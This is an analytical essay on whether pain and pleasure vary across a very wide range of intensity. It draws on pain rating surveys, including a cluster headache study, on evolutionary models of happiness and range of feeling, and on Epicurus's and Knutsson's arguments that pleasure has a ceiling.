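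Gómez-Emilsson (2022), in *Review of Log Scales*, mentions two further predictions that the survey data seemed to confirm. The first is that a few kinds of event, such as childbirth, should account for most of people's top experiences. The second is that people who have had the same two kinds of experience should usually agree about which is stronger. The second prediction supports the idea that pains and pleasures have a common order, but it doesn't show how wide the range is. People could agree that kidney stones are worse than broken bones whether the difference was 10% or a thousandfold. The first is not much better evidence of a wide range, since a few kinds of event could fill the top places in a narrow range as well.

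### The integer experience test

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's integer experience test is a thought experiment about adding pain and counting just-noticeable differences (JNDs). To answer critics who think the width of the range is arbitrary, they ask us to imagine switching one person between a wide and a narrow range for a few hours. The person would notice many more increases in pain with the wide range. The two conditions would feel different and lead to different reports, so the range must be more than a choice of units.

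The test compares each person only with themselves, so it does not matter whether different people use words in the same way. The test assumes that experiences vary in intensity and that people cannot detect infinitely small changes. A version for pleasure stops the count if extra pleasure turns into discomfort that the experimenter cannot remove. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that nobody could carry out the test in a laboratory.

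However, the number of JNDs measures how finely people can distinguish pains, whereas their hypothesis concerns the ratio between the strongest and weakest. Hardy and his colleagues counted 21 JNDs of heat pain. If each JND adds one unit of intensity, the strongest of those pains is 21 times as intense as the weakest. If each JND after the first multiplies the intensity by 1.26, the ratio is about 100, and if each one doubles it, the ratio is about a million.

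Gómez-Emilsson prefers the multiplying view. He compares it to the story of the chessboard on which the grains of rice double with each square and soon reach enormous numbers. If he is right, a person could switch from a narrow range to a wide one without gaining any steps, because each step could become larger. The integer experience test would then give the same score for both ranges and miss the difference it was meant to detect.

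A better answer to the critics would tie felt intensity to something that already has a ratio scale, such as time. If someone is indifferent between ten hours of one pain and one hour of another, we could call the second pain ten times as bad without relying on anyone's choice of labels. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recommend a similar survey about pleasure, which would ask how many fairly pleasant days people would swap for bland ones to get one more day as good as the best they can imagine.

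This method assumes that a pain's total badness grows in proportion to how long it lasts, and that people's choices follow how bad or good experiences really are. Neither is obvious, particularly at the extremes. Gómez-Emilsson quotes a passage, which he attributes to Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*, about gladly giving up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that comes before an epileptic seizure. If "a few" means five, each of those seconds is worth more than 60 million ordinary ones. Dostoevsky had epilepsy and probably knew the feeling, but the ten-year figure is not a measurement.

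### Cluster headache

Some illnesses cause pain that most survey respondents have never felt. Cluster headache causes attacks of pain on one side of the face, often with a watering eye and restlessness. According to a review in the *BMJ* co-written by the neurologist Mark Burish, the attacks last from 15 minutes to three hours, occur up to eight times a day, and may be among the most painful experiences a person can have.

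*Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (Burish et al., 2021) reports an internet survey of 1,604 patients. The patients rated a cluster headache attack from 0 to 10, and rated any other painful conditions they had experienced.

| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Cluster headache | 9.7 |
| Labour pain | 7.2 |
| Pancreatitis | 7.0 |
| Kidney stones | 6.9 |

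The patients who rated labour pain, for example, had felt both pains themselves, so their ratings avoid some of the problems of comparing different people, who may have different ideas of the worst pain imaginable. The result also bears on the ceiling of 10.5 dols that Hardy and Javert proposed after one woman matched her labour pain to the strongest heat they could apply. If cluster headache is much worse than labour, 10.5 dols is probably not the most intense pain anyone can experience. (The comparison is rough, because it sets an average rating of labour against one woman's worst contractions, and some of the patients may have had an epidural.)

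The ratings don't show how much worse cluster headache is than labour. If they were proportional to felt intensity, cluster headache would be about 1.35 times as intense. But 72% of the patients gave it a 10, the highest rating available. Those patients might all have felt roughly the same pain, or some might have felt pain many times stronger than others.

There is some evidence that a 10 from these patients meant more pain than a 9. Patients who gave the maximum were more likely to have watering or bloodshot eyes during attacks (91% against 85%), swollen eyelids (77% against 66%) and a sweating face (60% against 49%). These signs do not depend on how patients use the rating scale, but patients reported them too, and someone inclined to describe an illness as severe might also report more symptoms. The differences are also small, and they support only ranking a 10 above a 9, without showing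 how much more pain it represents.

The patients were also rating a typical attack from memory. In diaries, patients rate many of their attacks well below 10, so some attacks are much milder than the survey average suggests, although this does not make the worst ones less severe.

### Scales described as logarithmic

Some people who rate severe pain say their ratings are not proportional to its intensity. Patients with cluster headache often use the KIP scale, which runs from 0 to 10. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy report that, according to the scale's instructions, a KIP 10 is ten times as intense as a KIP 5, not twice as intense. If each point multiplies the intensity by the same factor, that factor is about 1.6, and a KIP 10 is about 63 times as intense as a KIP 1, rather than ten times.

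The entomologist Justin Schmidt created a four-point scale for insect stings after being stung by more than 80 species. A honeybee scored 2, a harvester ant 3 and a bullet ant 4. In an interview that Gómez-Emilsson quotes, Schmidt said that ten honeybee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. If each point on the scale represents a tenfold increase, a sting rated 4 is a thousand times as intense as one rated 1.

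Schmidt's comparison, however, is between numbers of stings, and ten bee stings may not hurt ten times as much as one at any moment, since one pain can dull another. If ten stings at once hurt only three times as much as a single sting of the same kind, a harvester ant sting would be three times as intense as a bee sting, a bullet ant sting nine times as intense, and the whole scale would cover a 27-fold range. Schmidt also introduced the comparison with "I kind of tell people", so it sounds more like a way of conveying how bad the stings are than a rule he followed when rating them.

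A sceptic can object that calling a scale logarithmic does not make the pains on it any stronger. The best reply is that people would not use the top of a logarithmic scale unless they had pains that strong, and patients do report a KIP 10, just as Schmidt rated some insect stings a 4. This reply works only if they followed the logarithmic rule, because someone who gives the highest rating to the worst pain they know will use the top of any scale.

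Still, these people know more about severe pain than most of us, and none of them describes it as only slightly worse than ordinary pain. The chronic pain patient Neil Clement, whom Gómez-Emilsson also quotes, calls the difference between a 6 and a 10 exponential. This is good evidence that the numbers understate a large difference, but poor evidence of how large it is, since estimates can vary as much as the figures of 63 and 1,000 do.

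### Reports of extreme pleasure

Evidence about the top of the pleasure scale is even less precise. Gómez-Emilsson cites Buddhist meditators who describe states of absorption, called jhanas, as growing waves of pleasure that end in ecstasy and can make a pain in the legs disappear. He also cites interviews with people who have ecstatic seizures, including a 64-year-old woman who described an immense joy "above physical sensations". These people felt something far better than their ordinary pleasures, but they did not say how many times better.

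Users of psychedelic drugs sometimes do give numbers for intensity. Gómez-Emilsson suggests that 100 micrograms of LSD may make experience 50% more intense than normal, 200 micrograms two or three times as intense, and 300 micrograms perhaps ten times. People who have taken strong doses of the drug 5-MeO-DMT usually tell him it was at least a hundred times as intense as everyday life. He acknowledges many reasons for scepticism, including that a drug might make an experience seem immensely significant, so that people overestimate its intensity afterwards. These estimates also concern the intensity of experience as a whole, and an overwhelming experience may be terrifying, or neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

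### Whether people use 0–10 scales linearly

If people use 0–10 scales linearly, so that equal steps on the scale stand for equal steps in feeling, their ratings are hard to reconcile with a very wide range of pleasure and pain. *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) tentatively defends a version of this assumption, in which the difference between a 2 and a 3 for one person is the same as the difference between a 5 and a 6 for another.

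He argues, as he did in earlier work, that people give ratings to be understood. A person who wants others to interpret a 7 correctly will use the scale as they expect others to. Equal steps are the obvious choice, since most familiar measures, such as distance and weight, work that way, and a logarithmic scale would require much harder mental arithmetic.

Surveys give this some support. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy report that Samuelsson and colleagues asked people in 2023 how they used 0–10 scales of wellbeing, and 56% said they used them linearly, though people may intend to use equal steps without managing it. In the same study, people answered on both an 11-point scale and a 10,001-point scale. Individuals' answers did not always agree, but the averages on the two scales had a linear relationship. This shows that people on average treat the two scales alike, but not that either scale is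 proportional to feeling, since both could be distorted in the same way.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022) compared ratings with behaviour instead. They found that the less satisfied people said they were with some part of their lives, such as a job, the more likely they were to change it, and the relationship was nearly linear. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that the chance of acting need not be proportional to feeling. They are right, particularly about extremes, because no probability can exceed 1. Someone already certain to leave a job cannot become more likely to leave, however miserable it makes them.

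More recent experiments suggest that people use wellbeing scales in a nearly linear way, though even mild departures from linearity can considerably change the trade-offs that economists calculate from the ratings. The main weakness of all this evidence is that it concerns happiness and life satisfaction at fairly ordinary levels. A person could space their ratings of jobs and holidays evenly and still not know how to rate a cluster headache on the same scale.

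Two familiar findings in psychology and economics don't establish a narrow range either. After a major event, people often drift back towards their usual level of happiness, although researchers dispute how far. This finding concerns how long a feeling lasts, not how strong it was at its peak. Economists also observe that each additional unit of a good usually adds less satisfaction than the one before. This may make very intense pleasures hard to reach by consuming more of the same good, but it leaves open how intense they would be if we reached them another way.

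### Compression near the top of the scale

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that both sides may be partly right. People might use a 0–10 scale in roughly equal steps up to about 8 or 9, mostly for everyday pains, and then squeeze a huge range of more intense experience into what remains. They compare this to a child who counts to ten before starting a task, realises that more time is needed, and adds nine and a half and nine and three quarters.

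Hardy's early subjects seem to have had this problem when they rated some pains 11 or 12 on a ten-point scale, which a slider that stops at 10 would not allow.

The compression has to be extreme to give a range of 100. If a rating of 1 means one unit of pain and each number up to 9 adds another unit, the worst pain, rated 10, would need to be at least 100 units. The last step would then cover at least 91 units, while the others covered one each. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy advise analysts to check whether their conclusions would hold if the step from 8 to 10 were as large as the step from 0 to 8. That would make the worst pain only 16 times as intense as a pain rated 1, still far from their own hypothesis.

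The 2019 survey could not test one prediction of their proposal, because almost all its ratings were near the top of the scale. If people use the lower part of the scale linearly, someone who rates two mild pains 2 and 4 should say the second is about twice as intense as the first. If people instead say it is five times as intense, the ratios they state exceed the ratios of their scores at the bottom of the scale as well as at the top. This would suggest that people use the whole scale nonlinearly, or that they exaggerate whenever they are asked for a ratio.

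The answer matters for medicine. If pain scales are compressed at the top, so that each point there covers a larger difference in intensity, bringing one patient down from a 10 to an 8 may do more good than bringing several down from a 6 to a 3, even though treating the several would lower the average rating more.

### A wide range can still have a limit

The evidence makes a range wider than ten to one fairly likely, at least for pain. People who have had severe pain consistently say that ordinary numbers understate it, and the studies of linear scale use don't show what happens at the extremes. A range of a hundred to one is plausible but unproven, and nobody has good evidence for a specific larger figure.

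Even a millionfold range would be finite. The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis sets a minimum for the range but no maximum, so it allows for a limit at a thousand times the mildest pain or no limit at all. The lognormal distribution allows intensities of any size, but so few people have felt the most extreme pains that a small survey could not show where actual intensities stop. Gómez-Emilsson argues for a very wide range but denies that anyone has ever had an infinite experience. He thinks people who describe "infinite consciousness" on 5-MeO-DMT may be noticing that the experience has no internal boundaries, as a flat creature living on the surface of a doughnut could travel forever without reaching an edge.

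Patients who have had thousands of cluster headaches could provide better evidence of a limit. If their pain has a maximum that attacks often reach, their worst attack should be no worse than their second worst. If the intensity of attacks follows the 1/*x* power law with no maximum, the worst attack should be at least twice as intense as any other for half of these patients, however many attacks they have had. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy write that the ratio between the top two experiences can approach one on any continuous distribution, given enough experiences. This is not true of a power law.

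The patients would need a scale that doesn't stop at 10. If they said their worst attacks were equally bad, the limit might come from the illness or the nerves of the face, and a different pain might exceed it. They might also have been in too much pain to notice that one attack was worse than another.

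## Whether evolution would favour a wide range of feeling

How much intensity an animal can use depends on what feelings do for it. If our strongest pains are a hundred times as intense as our mildest, we might expect the difference to have helped our ancestors survive, since someone whose burns hurt barely more than an itch might be slow to drop a hot pan. But to drop the pan, a person only has to put the burn ahead of the itch, and it isn't obvious why the burn would have to feel a hundred times as strong for that.

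### Why only differences in feeling would matter

Genes can fix some responses in advance, such as blinking when something nears the eye. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that this doesn't work when circumstances change faster than genes do. No gene could have prepared anyone to buy breakfast at a drive-through restaurant, but genes can make it pleasant to stop being hungry, and a person who wants that pleasure will work out how to use the drive-through. On this view, feelings act as scores for outcomes, and an animal picks the action it expects to score best.

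Pleasures and pains can guide choices well even if they are all tiny. Suppose a monkey expects a pleasure of 6 from figs and 3 from leaves, so it chooses the figs. If all its pleasures and pains were a thousandth as strong, it would expect 0.006 from figs and 0.003 from leaves, and would still choose the figs. It would also take the same risks. A 60% chance of figs is worth 3.6 on the first scale and 0.0036 on the second, which is more than the value of certain leaves on each scale. Adding the same amount to every feeling would not change its choices either.

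If an animal always chose the action with the best expected feeling, its feelings would affect its survival only through how they compared with one another. Robson and Samuelson point out that a limit on how strong feelings can be would then do no harm, however low it was. The limit starts to matter once animals make mistakes when choosing between options that feel nearly the same.

### Rayo and Becker's model

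The economists Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for measuring which action is best. They imagine a forager who chooses an action, such as which valley to search. Her choice and her luck together determine how much food she finds, *y*. She then feels an amount of happiness *V*(*y*), which never falls as *y* rises. Foragers who find more food leave more descendants, so selection favours whichever function *V* leads to the most food. In a 2005 draft of the paper, Rayo and Becker set out two constraints on it:

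- Happiness always lies between 0 and 1.
- The forager cannot rank two actions if their expected happiness differs by no more than a small amount, *ε*.

Neither constraint is a problem alone. Without the second, she would choose the best valley with any *V* that rises at all. Without the first, *V* could be so steep that one extra fruit made an enormous difference to how she felt, and she would almost never confuse two valleys. With both, happiness can rise by only 1 in total, so it matters at which amounts of fruit it rises.

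Suppose one valley yields 100 fruits on average and another yields 97. Yields follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and *ε* is 0.05.

1. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 200, the valleys offer an expected happiness of 0.5 and 0.485. The difference is only 0.015, so she cannot tell which is better.
2. If happiness is instead 1 for any yield of at least 98.5 and 0 for anything less, the better valley makes her happy about 56% of the time and the other about 44%. The difference is now 0.12, and she can tell.
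3. In a drought, the averages fall to 60 and 57. Neither valley has any real chance of yielding 98.5 fruits, so both promise nothing but misery and she cannot tell them apart.
4. If the cut-off moves down to 58.5, the difference is 0.12 again.

Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump of this kind is the best possible shape for *V* in their model. The difference in expected happiness between the best action and a slightly worse one is

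∫ *V*(*y*) [*f*(*y* | best) − *f*(*y* | worse)] d*y*

where *f* is the probability density of each yield. To make this as large as possible, *V* should be 1 for every yield that is likelier under the best action and 0 for every yield that is likelier under the worse one. They assume that the two density curves cross only once, so there is one cut-off. As *ε* shrinks towards zero, the cut-off approaches the average yield of the best action.

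The cut-off should therefore depend on anything that helps to predict that average. If one year's conditions usually carry over to the next, the cut-off should depend on the forager's own past yields, which would explain why people get used to what they have. If neighbours share the forager's weather, it should depend on their yields too, which would explain why people compare themselves with others. In this model the forager is, on average, no happier in a rich period than in a poor one.

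Happiness adjusts to circumstances, which partly removes the need for a wide range of feeling. A forager whose happiness never adjusted would need a different intensity for every level of food from famine to plenty, while one whose happiness adjusts can use the same narrow range in famine and plenty.

A forager who foresaw this adjustment might hold back this year so that next year's harvest would please her more. Robson and Samuelson argue that selection would therefore favour people who don't foresee it. They cite research in which people expected to be much happier in California, although Californians are no happier than anyone else. If Robson and Samuelson are right, people may work hard for something because they overestimate how good it will feel, so their effort is poor evidence that the pleasure is intense.

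### The bound is an assumption

Rayo and Becker assume, without proving it, that happiness has a limit, on the grounds that a brain has a finite number of nerve cells. Robson and Samuelson also point to the levelling off of nerve responses during brain stimulation. The forager in Rayo and Becker's model would choose better with a wider range of happiness, so they add that widening the range must eventually have a drawback, such as requiring a larger reward system in the brain. They do not estimate how large the drawback would be.

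Their results don't depend on where the limits are, and they chose 0 and 1 for convenience. A forager whose happiness runs from 0 to 1,000 and who cannot detect differences of 50 or less makes the same choices as one whose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and who cannot detect differences of 0.05 or less. In both cases the range is 20 times the smallest usable difference, and only that ratio affects how much food the forager finds. Selection should therefore favour a higher ratio, which could come from stronger feelings or from a better ability to tell feelings apart.

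An appendix to the 2005 draft replaces the fixed limits with a penalty of *d*ⁿ/*n* for happiness that differs from a neutral level by an amount *d*. If yields follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, the best happiness function makes *d*ⁿ⁻¹ equal to the distance between the yield and the cut-off. Happiness then rises in a straight line with the yield when *n* is 2, and with the cube root of the distance from the cut-off when *n* is 4. In the second case, a yield 8 units above the cut-off raises happiness by 2, and a yield 27 units above raises it by 3.

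The second curve gets flatter but never stops rising. Happiness has a top and bottom only as *n* goes to infinity, when deviations of less than 1 carry no penalty and deviations of more than 1 carry an infinite one. So a greater penalty for stronger feelings would not by itself give an animal a maximum intensity of feeling. It would make extreme feelings rare, because yields far above the cut-off are rare.

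### Range and resolution

The two ways of improving the forager's choices correspond to the range of an animal's feelings and their resolution (how finely it can tell intensities apart). Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim, who come from evolutionary biology and work on measuring animal welfare, drew this distinction in 2025. They treat range and resolution as independent, which gives four combinations.

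| | Low resolution | High resolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow range** | A few mild feelings | Many mild feelings with fine differences between them |
| **Wide range** | A few feelings, some of them extreme | Many feelings, from faint to extreme |

Humans belong in the bottom right. Nobody knows where earthworms or shrimp belong, if they feel anything at all, or which combination the first animals with feelings had.

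Two animals could each tell ten intensities of pain apart, with strengths running from 1 to 10 in steps of 1 for the first animal and from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100 for the second. When both are thirsty and have a cut leg, the first might feel a thirst of 7 and a pain of 4, and the second a thirst of 700 and a pain of 400. Both would go to drink, and they would make the same trade-offs elsewhere, because every feeling in the second animal is exactly a hundred times as strong as its counterpart in the first. If they are otherwise alike, no experiment on their behaviour could reveal which one suffers more.

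Selection can't favour one over the other for its behaviour either. It could do so only if their nervous systems differed in some way that affected survival, for instance because one used more energy.

### The argument from cost

Alonso and Schuck-Paim think that intense feelings probably do cost more, and that this gives us a reason to doubt that simple animals have them. *The (Ψ) Interspecific Affect GPT*, a later post in their series, sums up the view that extreme intensities need an adaptive justification and do not follow automatically from a complex brain. We can set out the argument as follows:

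1. Stronger feelings use more energy or need more elaborate nervous systems.
2. Beyond some point, a wider range of feeling does not help an animal to survive or reproduce.
3. Selection tends to remove costs that bring no benefit.
4. So animals tend to evolve a range no wider than is useful to them.

Premise 3 is a familiar idea in biology. For example, many fish living in dark caves have lost their eyes. The premise has exceptions, because a small enough disadvantage can persist by chance, especially in a small population. It also requires that the range can shrink without damaging something else the animal needs.

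Premise 2 is more doubtful than the example of the two animals suggests, because finer resolution also takes resources, such as extra circuits to register and compare many intensities. Suppose that random activity in an animal's nerves makes every feeling vary by about 5 units. On a scale from 0 to 10 it could hardly tell any two feelings apart, while on a scale from 0 to 1,000 it could tell apart dozens. Stretching the scale might then take fewer resources than making the nerves less noisy. But if the noise grows in proportion to the feeling, doubling every feeling also doubles the noise, and the animal gains nothing.

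The evidence for premise 1 is indirect. In some experiments, people showed activity in more of the brain when a stimulus hurt more. But these experiments compare stronger and weaker pains within the same kind of brain, so they don't show that an animal whose brain uses more energy can feel worse pain than an animal whose brain uses less. Prolonged pain and stress can also slow an animal's growth and disrupt its reproduction. But these are effects of being in distress for a long time, and being able to feel a few seconds of agony may affect an animal quite differently.

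A reader of Alonso and Schuck-Paim's later paper on the costs and benefits of sentience challenged premise 1 with two imaginary creatures, Dolores and Mildred. Each is among the first of her kind to feel anything, and all she feels is pain when she is about to starve. They differ only in that Dolores's pain is severe and Mildred's is mild, though still enough to make Mildred put finding food before everything else.

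Mildred is just as likely as Dolores to forget to drink. Dolores's agony distracts her from other needs, but Mildred has no other feelings to compete with her mild pain. Dolores's nervous system might need more resources, but it is unclear how anyone could know this, since for all we know the milder and subtler feeling takes more to produce.

Alonso replied that Dolores's extra pain might make no difference to selection if producing it took no extra resources, though he still does not think that is the most likely case. He said he would not claim that more intense feelings generally take more resources, only that some ways of producing them may involve more of the nervous system.

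This is a reasonable reply, but it weakens the argument considerably. If the extra pain doesn't reduce fitness, selection would not make Dolores's descendants suffer less than she does or Mildred's suffer more. Their range of feeling would depend on accidents of how their nervous systems developed. To show that selection would limit the range, one would have to show that severe pain reduces fitness more than mild pain does in creatures that are otherwise alike.

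Measuring energy use might help, though probably not much. In another exchange, Alonso accepted that higher energy use could reflect finer resolution, general arousal or preparation for movement instead of stronger feeling. He thinks the most promising comparisons are between closely related animals with similar nervous systems, but says even those results could only be more or less consistent with a higher limit on feeling.

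### Whether simple animals need extreme pain

Some writers draw the opposite conclusion about simple animals. The biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in 2011 that if pain teaches an animal what to avoid, a less intelligent animal might need more pain to learn the same lesson. A person can learn to avoid a hot stove from a warning or a slight burn, but an insect cannot understand a warning and may not remember a slight burn. An animal with few behavioural options might also do best with a few overwhelming signals. It would then belong in the bottom left of the table, with a wide range and low resolution.

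A drastic response does not require a strong feeling. A small electrical signal can set off a smoke alarm that empties a building. An animal could likewise flee at full speed from a mild pain if its nervous system were set to respond that way. Many rapid movements, including some of our own reflexes, do not depend on feeling at all. The same applies to learning. If a mild pain greatly changes an insect's memory, the insect will remember the lesson without suffering much. Perhaps some nervous systems can form lasting memories only after an intense feeling, but nobody has shown that simple ones work this way.

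Animal experiments mostly show how strong one motive is relative to another. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs electric shocks inside their shells in 2009 and found that the crabs were less willing to leave a better shell. This suggests that the crabs weigh the shock against the value of the shell. Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected trout with acid and showed them an unfamiliar object, which trout normally avoid. The injected fish showed less fear of it, but a painkiller restored their usual caution.

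The trout result is good evidence that something like pain took priority over fear. It doesn't show that the pain was intense by human standards. If trout feel both pain and fear a thousandth as strongly as we do, a relatively severe pain could still take priority over a relatively mild fear. The result does count against the idea that trout feel nothing at all, since the painkiller changed more than a simple reflex. (Comparing intensity between species raises further difficulties, because even a perfect record of a trout's choices contains no human feelings.)

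The extreme version of the opposing case is an animal with only two states, no pain and pain. Its single pain might be as bad as anything we can feel, since it has no milder one. Alonso and Schuck-Paim find this implausible because it treats the strength of pain as a matter of logic and ignores what a small nervous system can physically produce. They seem right that we can't infer that the pain must be terrible from its being the animal's only one, but we also can't infer that it must be mild without knowing how a nervous system produces intensity.

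Feelings could have become more complex without becoming more intense, which undercuts the argument people sometimes make that they must have started out weak because complex traits usually develop from simple ones. The first eyes could do little more than detect light, and as eyes evolved, they improved mainly in how much detail they could pick out. An eagle can see more sharply than a mouse without seeing a brighter world. If feelings evolved in the same way, later animals would have gained finer distinctions between feelings without necessarily gaining a wider range of intensity.

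### Whether emergencies require spare capacity

A better reason to expect a wide range of feeling is that animals sometimes face emergencies. An animal that felt its worst possible pain whenever it was a little hungry would have nothing stronger left to make it run from a fire. It therefore needs to be able to feel worse pain than it feels every day.

Ten intensities might give an animal enough spare capacity, if it keeps the tenth for threats to its life. The tenth has to outrank the other nine but need not be much stronger than the ninth. The need for spare capacity is therefore a reason to reserve a top level, but it is a reason to make that level extremely strong only if the animal would otherwise confuse it with the ninth. That might well happen in a panic, when many signals compete.

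In Rayo and Becker's model, a forager is equally unhappy with every yield below a cut-off, so a slightly disappointing harvest feels as bad as a disaster. This works when the cut-off has time to adjust to current conditions, but a fire may kill an animal before its feelings adjust. Rayo and Becker note that if the forager knows things about her situation that the cut-off does not take into account, her happiness should rise more gradually on either side of it. She then still feels some difference between unusually good or bad outcomes, but less difference between ordinary ones. A wider range of feeling would avoid this trade-off, if its drawbacks were small enough.

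Selection may also do little to stop an emergency signal from being far stronger than necessary. When an animal is burning, it hardly matters if pain distracts it from eating. False alarms do more harm, since an animal that feels agony over a harmless scratch may stop feeding or abandon a mate. Selection should therefore make extreme pain hard to trigger, but not necessarily less intense when it occurs.

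Extreme pain may also have evolved for no purpose. If nerve cells simply send stronger signals when there is more damage, then massive damage will cause terrible pain even if that pain is useless. Animals with such injuries often die before having more offspring, so selection would have little chance to remove this pain. Alonso replied that predators and fires threaten every generation, and that even a slightly better chance of escape can matter a great deal. He is probably right about pain that helps an animal escape, but the idea that extreme pain has no purpose is more convincing for pain that continues after escape has become impossible.

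### Minds that selection did not shape

None of these arguments sets a limit for all possible minds. Even if selection restricts every wild animal to the range of feeling it needs, a creature with a wider range could still exist, just as aircraft can fly faster than any bird. The argument that intense feeling has biological disadvantages would explain a failure to find it in simple animals, but would not show that simple animals with intense feelings are impossible.

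A brain shaped by natural selection may still be able to produce feelings that selection never acted on. If a brain electrode or a drug our ancestors never took produced a pleasure far stronger than any natural one, that would show that their brains allowed a wider range of feeling than they used. The pain of a cluster headache may already be an example, since it does not seem to help anyone avoid injury.

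Alonso and Schuck-Paim add that the burdens that might limit feeling in animals could be absent in a machine. They do not claim that any current machine feels anything. A computer can usually store the number 1,000 as easily as the number 10, and it has no body for prolonged stress to damage. If a machine had feelings, and larger numbers in it meant stronger ones, making its pain a hundred times worse might take almost no extra resources. But a programmer could also relabel the machine's ten pains with numbers from 100 to 1,000 without changing how any of them felt, so we would first have to know what makes one of its feelings stronger than another.

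## The Epicurean argument that pleasure has a ceiling

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) thought that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. If he was right, no possible mind could feel more pleasure than a person who feels no pain. That would be a uniform bound on pleasure, though not on pain.

### Epicurus's claim

In the third of the 40 short maxims in his *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus puts the limit of pleasure at the removal of all pain. In the eighteenth, he adds that once the pain of want has gone, pleasure in the body "only admits of variation". Someone who has eaten enough can still enjoy figs or honey, and these pleasures will differ, but neither will be greater than that of not being hungry. The mind reaches its own limit of pleasure by thinking through whatever frightens it most, such as death.

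Epicurus claims in the nineteenth maxim that unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time. This concerns the quantity of pleasure, and the claim that pleasure has a maximum intensity does not depend on it. Someone could accept that there is a maximum and still prefer two days at that intensity to one.

Most of Epicurus's writings are lost. The fullest surviving defence of the limit on pleasure is in Cicero's *About the Ends of Goods and Evils, Book I*, a dialogue from 45 BC in which a character called Torquatus speaks for Epicurus and Cicero argues against him. Konstan (2012), in *Epicurean Happiness*, calls Cicero a prejudiced source but thinks Torquatus's account of pleasure is broadly faithful.

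Torquatus argues that the absence of pain is a pleasure because we are gratified when a pain stops, and whatever gratifies us is a pleasure. But this relief is a response to the pain stopping, and it fades. A person whose toothache ended a minute ago may be delighted, while a month later they feel nothing special about the tooth. Even if the absence of pain were always a pleasure, it might not be the greatest one.

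Epicurus had a better argument available. In a letter that Konstan translates, he writes that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us. Torquatus uses a similar idea to answer the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who argued that pleasure cannot be good because a hand in its normal condition wants nothing. Torquatus replies that the hand wants nothing because being free of pain is already pleasure. We can reconstruct the argument as follows:

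1. Anyone who is aware of their condition feels either pleasure or pain, since no state between them is neutral.
2. So someone who feels no pain feels pleasure.
3. If that person's pleasure could be greater, they would lack something.
4. Anyone who lacks something feels a want, and an unsatisfied want is a pain.
5. So the pleasure of someone who feels no pain could not be greater.

The argument uses "lack" in two different senses. The philosopher Tim O'Keefe, quoted in Knutsson (2022), imagines a person who is warm, full and not thirsty, and who greatly enjoys a small chocolate that somebody offers them. Before the offer, they lacked the chocolate in the sense that they didn't have it, which is all that premise 3 can plausibly mean. But premise 4 requires that they felt a want, and they didn't.

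The conclusion also doesn't cover mixed experiences. A great joy with a slight ache might be better than painless calm, even if nothing could improve the calm. Epicurus tried to rule this out by claiming there is no pain while pleasure is present. Yet in his next maxim he mentions pain that barely outweighs pleasure in the body, so he seems to have thought the two could occur together.

### Cicero's objections

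Cicero attacked premise 1. In *Book II* of the dialogue he says that a man eating a good dinner feels pleasure, a man on the rack feels pain, and a vast number of people in between feel neither. He then asks whether someone who mixes a drink for another person, without being thirsty himself, feels the same pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it. Torquatus complains about quibbling and asks to go back to long speeches. By his own principles he should have said that the man mixing the drink has the greater pleasure, provided nothing else is troubling him, because the drinker is still a little thirsty. That is hard to believe. (Cicero wrote both parts, however, so Torquatus's evasion doesn't show that real Epicureans had no answer.)

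Cicero also could not see how a pleasure could vary without increasing. Torquatus distinguishes the "kinetic" pleasure of quenching a thirst from the "static" pleasure of having quenched it. Konstan thinks the kinetic pleasures of the body are instead unnecessary extras, such as sweet smells and delicious tastes. If a delicious taste is a pleasure added to another pleasure, it seems there should be more pleasure than before.

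A post on the blog Kenodoxia (2007) gives two possible meanings of "variation". The pleasure might feel different from one occasion to the next, or it might feel the same and only have different causes. Torquatus contrasts variation with growth in size, which suggests that he meant a difference in how the pleasure feels. Pleasure at its maximum could vary in this way, just as a lamp at full brightness can change from red to blue without getting brighter. But Epicurus still needed to show that pleasure reaches its maximum as soon as the pain stops.

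### Knutsson's undisturbed experiences

Knutsson defends a modern version of the view. He calls an experience undisturbed if it is completely free of unpleasant feelings, and claims that no experience feels better than an undisturbed one. He lists over a hundred disturbances, including ache, boredom, regret, loneliness, unpleasant effort and the feeling of being a burden on others. Even a faint sense that something ought to be better counts as a disturbance. Epicurus held that undisturbed experiences are pleasant, but Knutsson does not claim this.

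Knutsson's main evidence is introspection. Whenever he feels better, it seems to him that he is less disturbed, and he finds nothing else positive in so-called pleasures. Other people do find something more, such as the philosopher Aaron Smuts, who wrote that all pleasurable experiences share a kind of "warm hum". Knutsson accepts that people may feel such a hum but denies that it makes an experience better than an undisturbed one. It is unclear how either could show the other to be wrong.

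Knutsson also argues that we can explain behaviour without assuming any pleasure above the ceiling, since people may go to parties and concerts to escape boredom and frustration. Natural selection would not require such pleasure either, because an animal only needs to feel better after eating than before. These points show that people could behave as they do without pleasure above the ceiling, but not that they never feel it.

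Knutsson spends most time on the objection that ordinary life is full of counterexamples, such as O'Keefe's chocolate. A counterexample needs an undisturbed experience and a second one that feels better, and he doubts that anyone can produce either. When he pays attention, he always notices some bodily discomfort, such as the floor pressing on the soles of his feet, and some mental disturbance, such as boredom. These disturbances seem substantial to him and can include serious discontentment with some aspect of the world. Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher who thinks he suffers far less than most people, also says he always finds some disturbance. Another person told Knutsson that he sometimes notices none while meditating. Knutsson suggests that people can overlook a disturbance because they are used to it or are poor at observing their own feelings. The person in O'Keefe's example may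 therefore have been slightly bored before the chocolate arrived.

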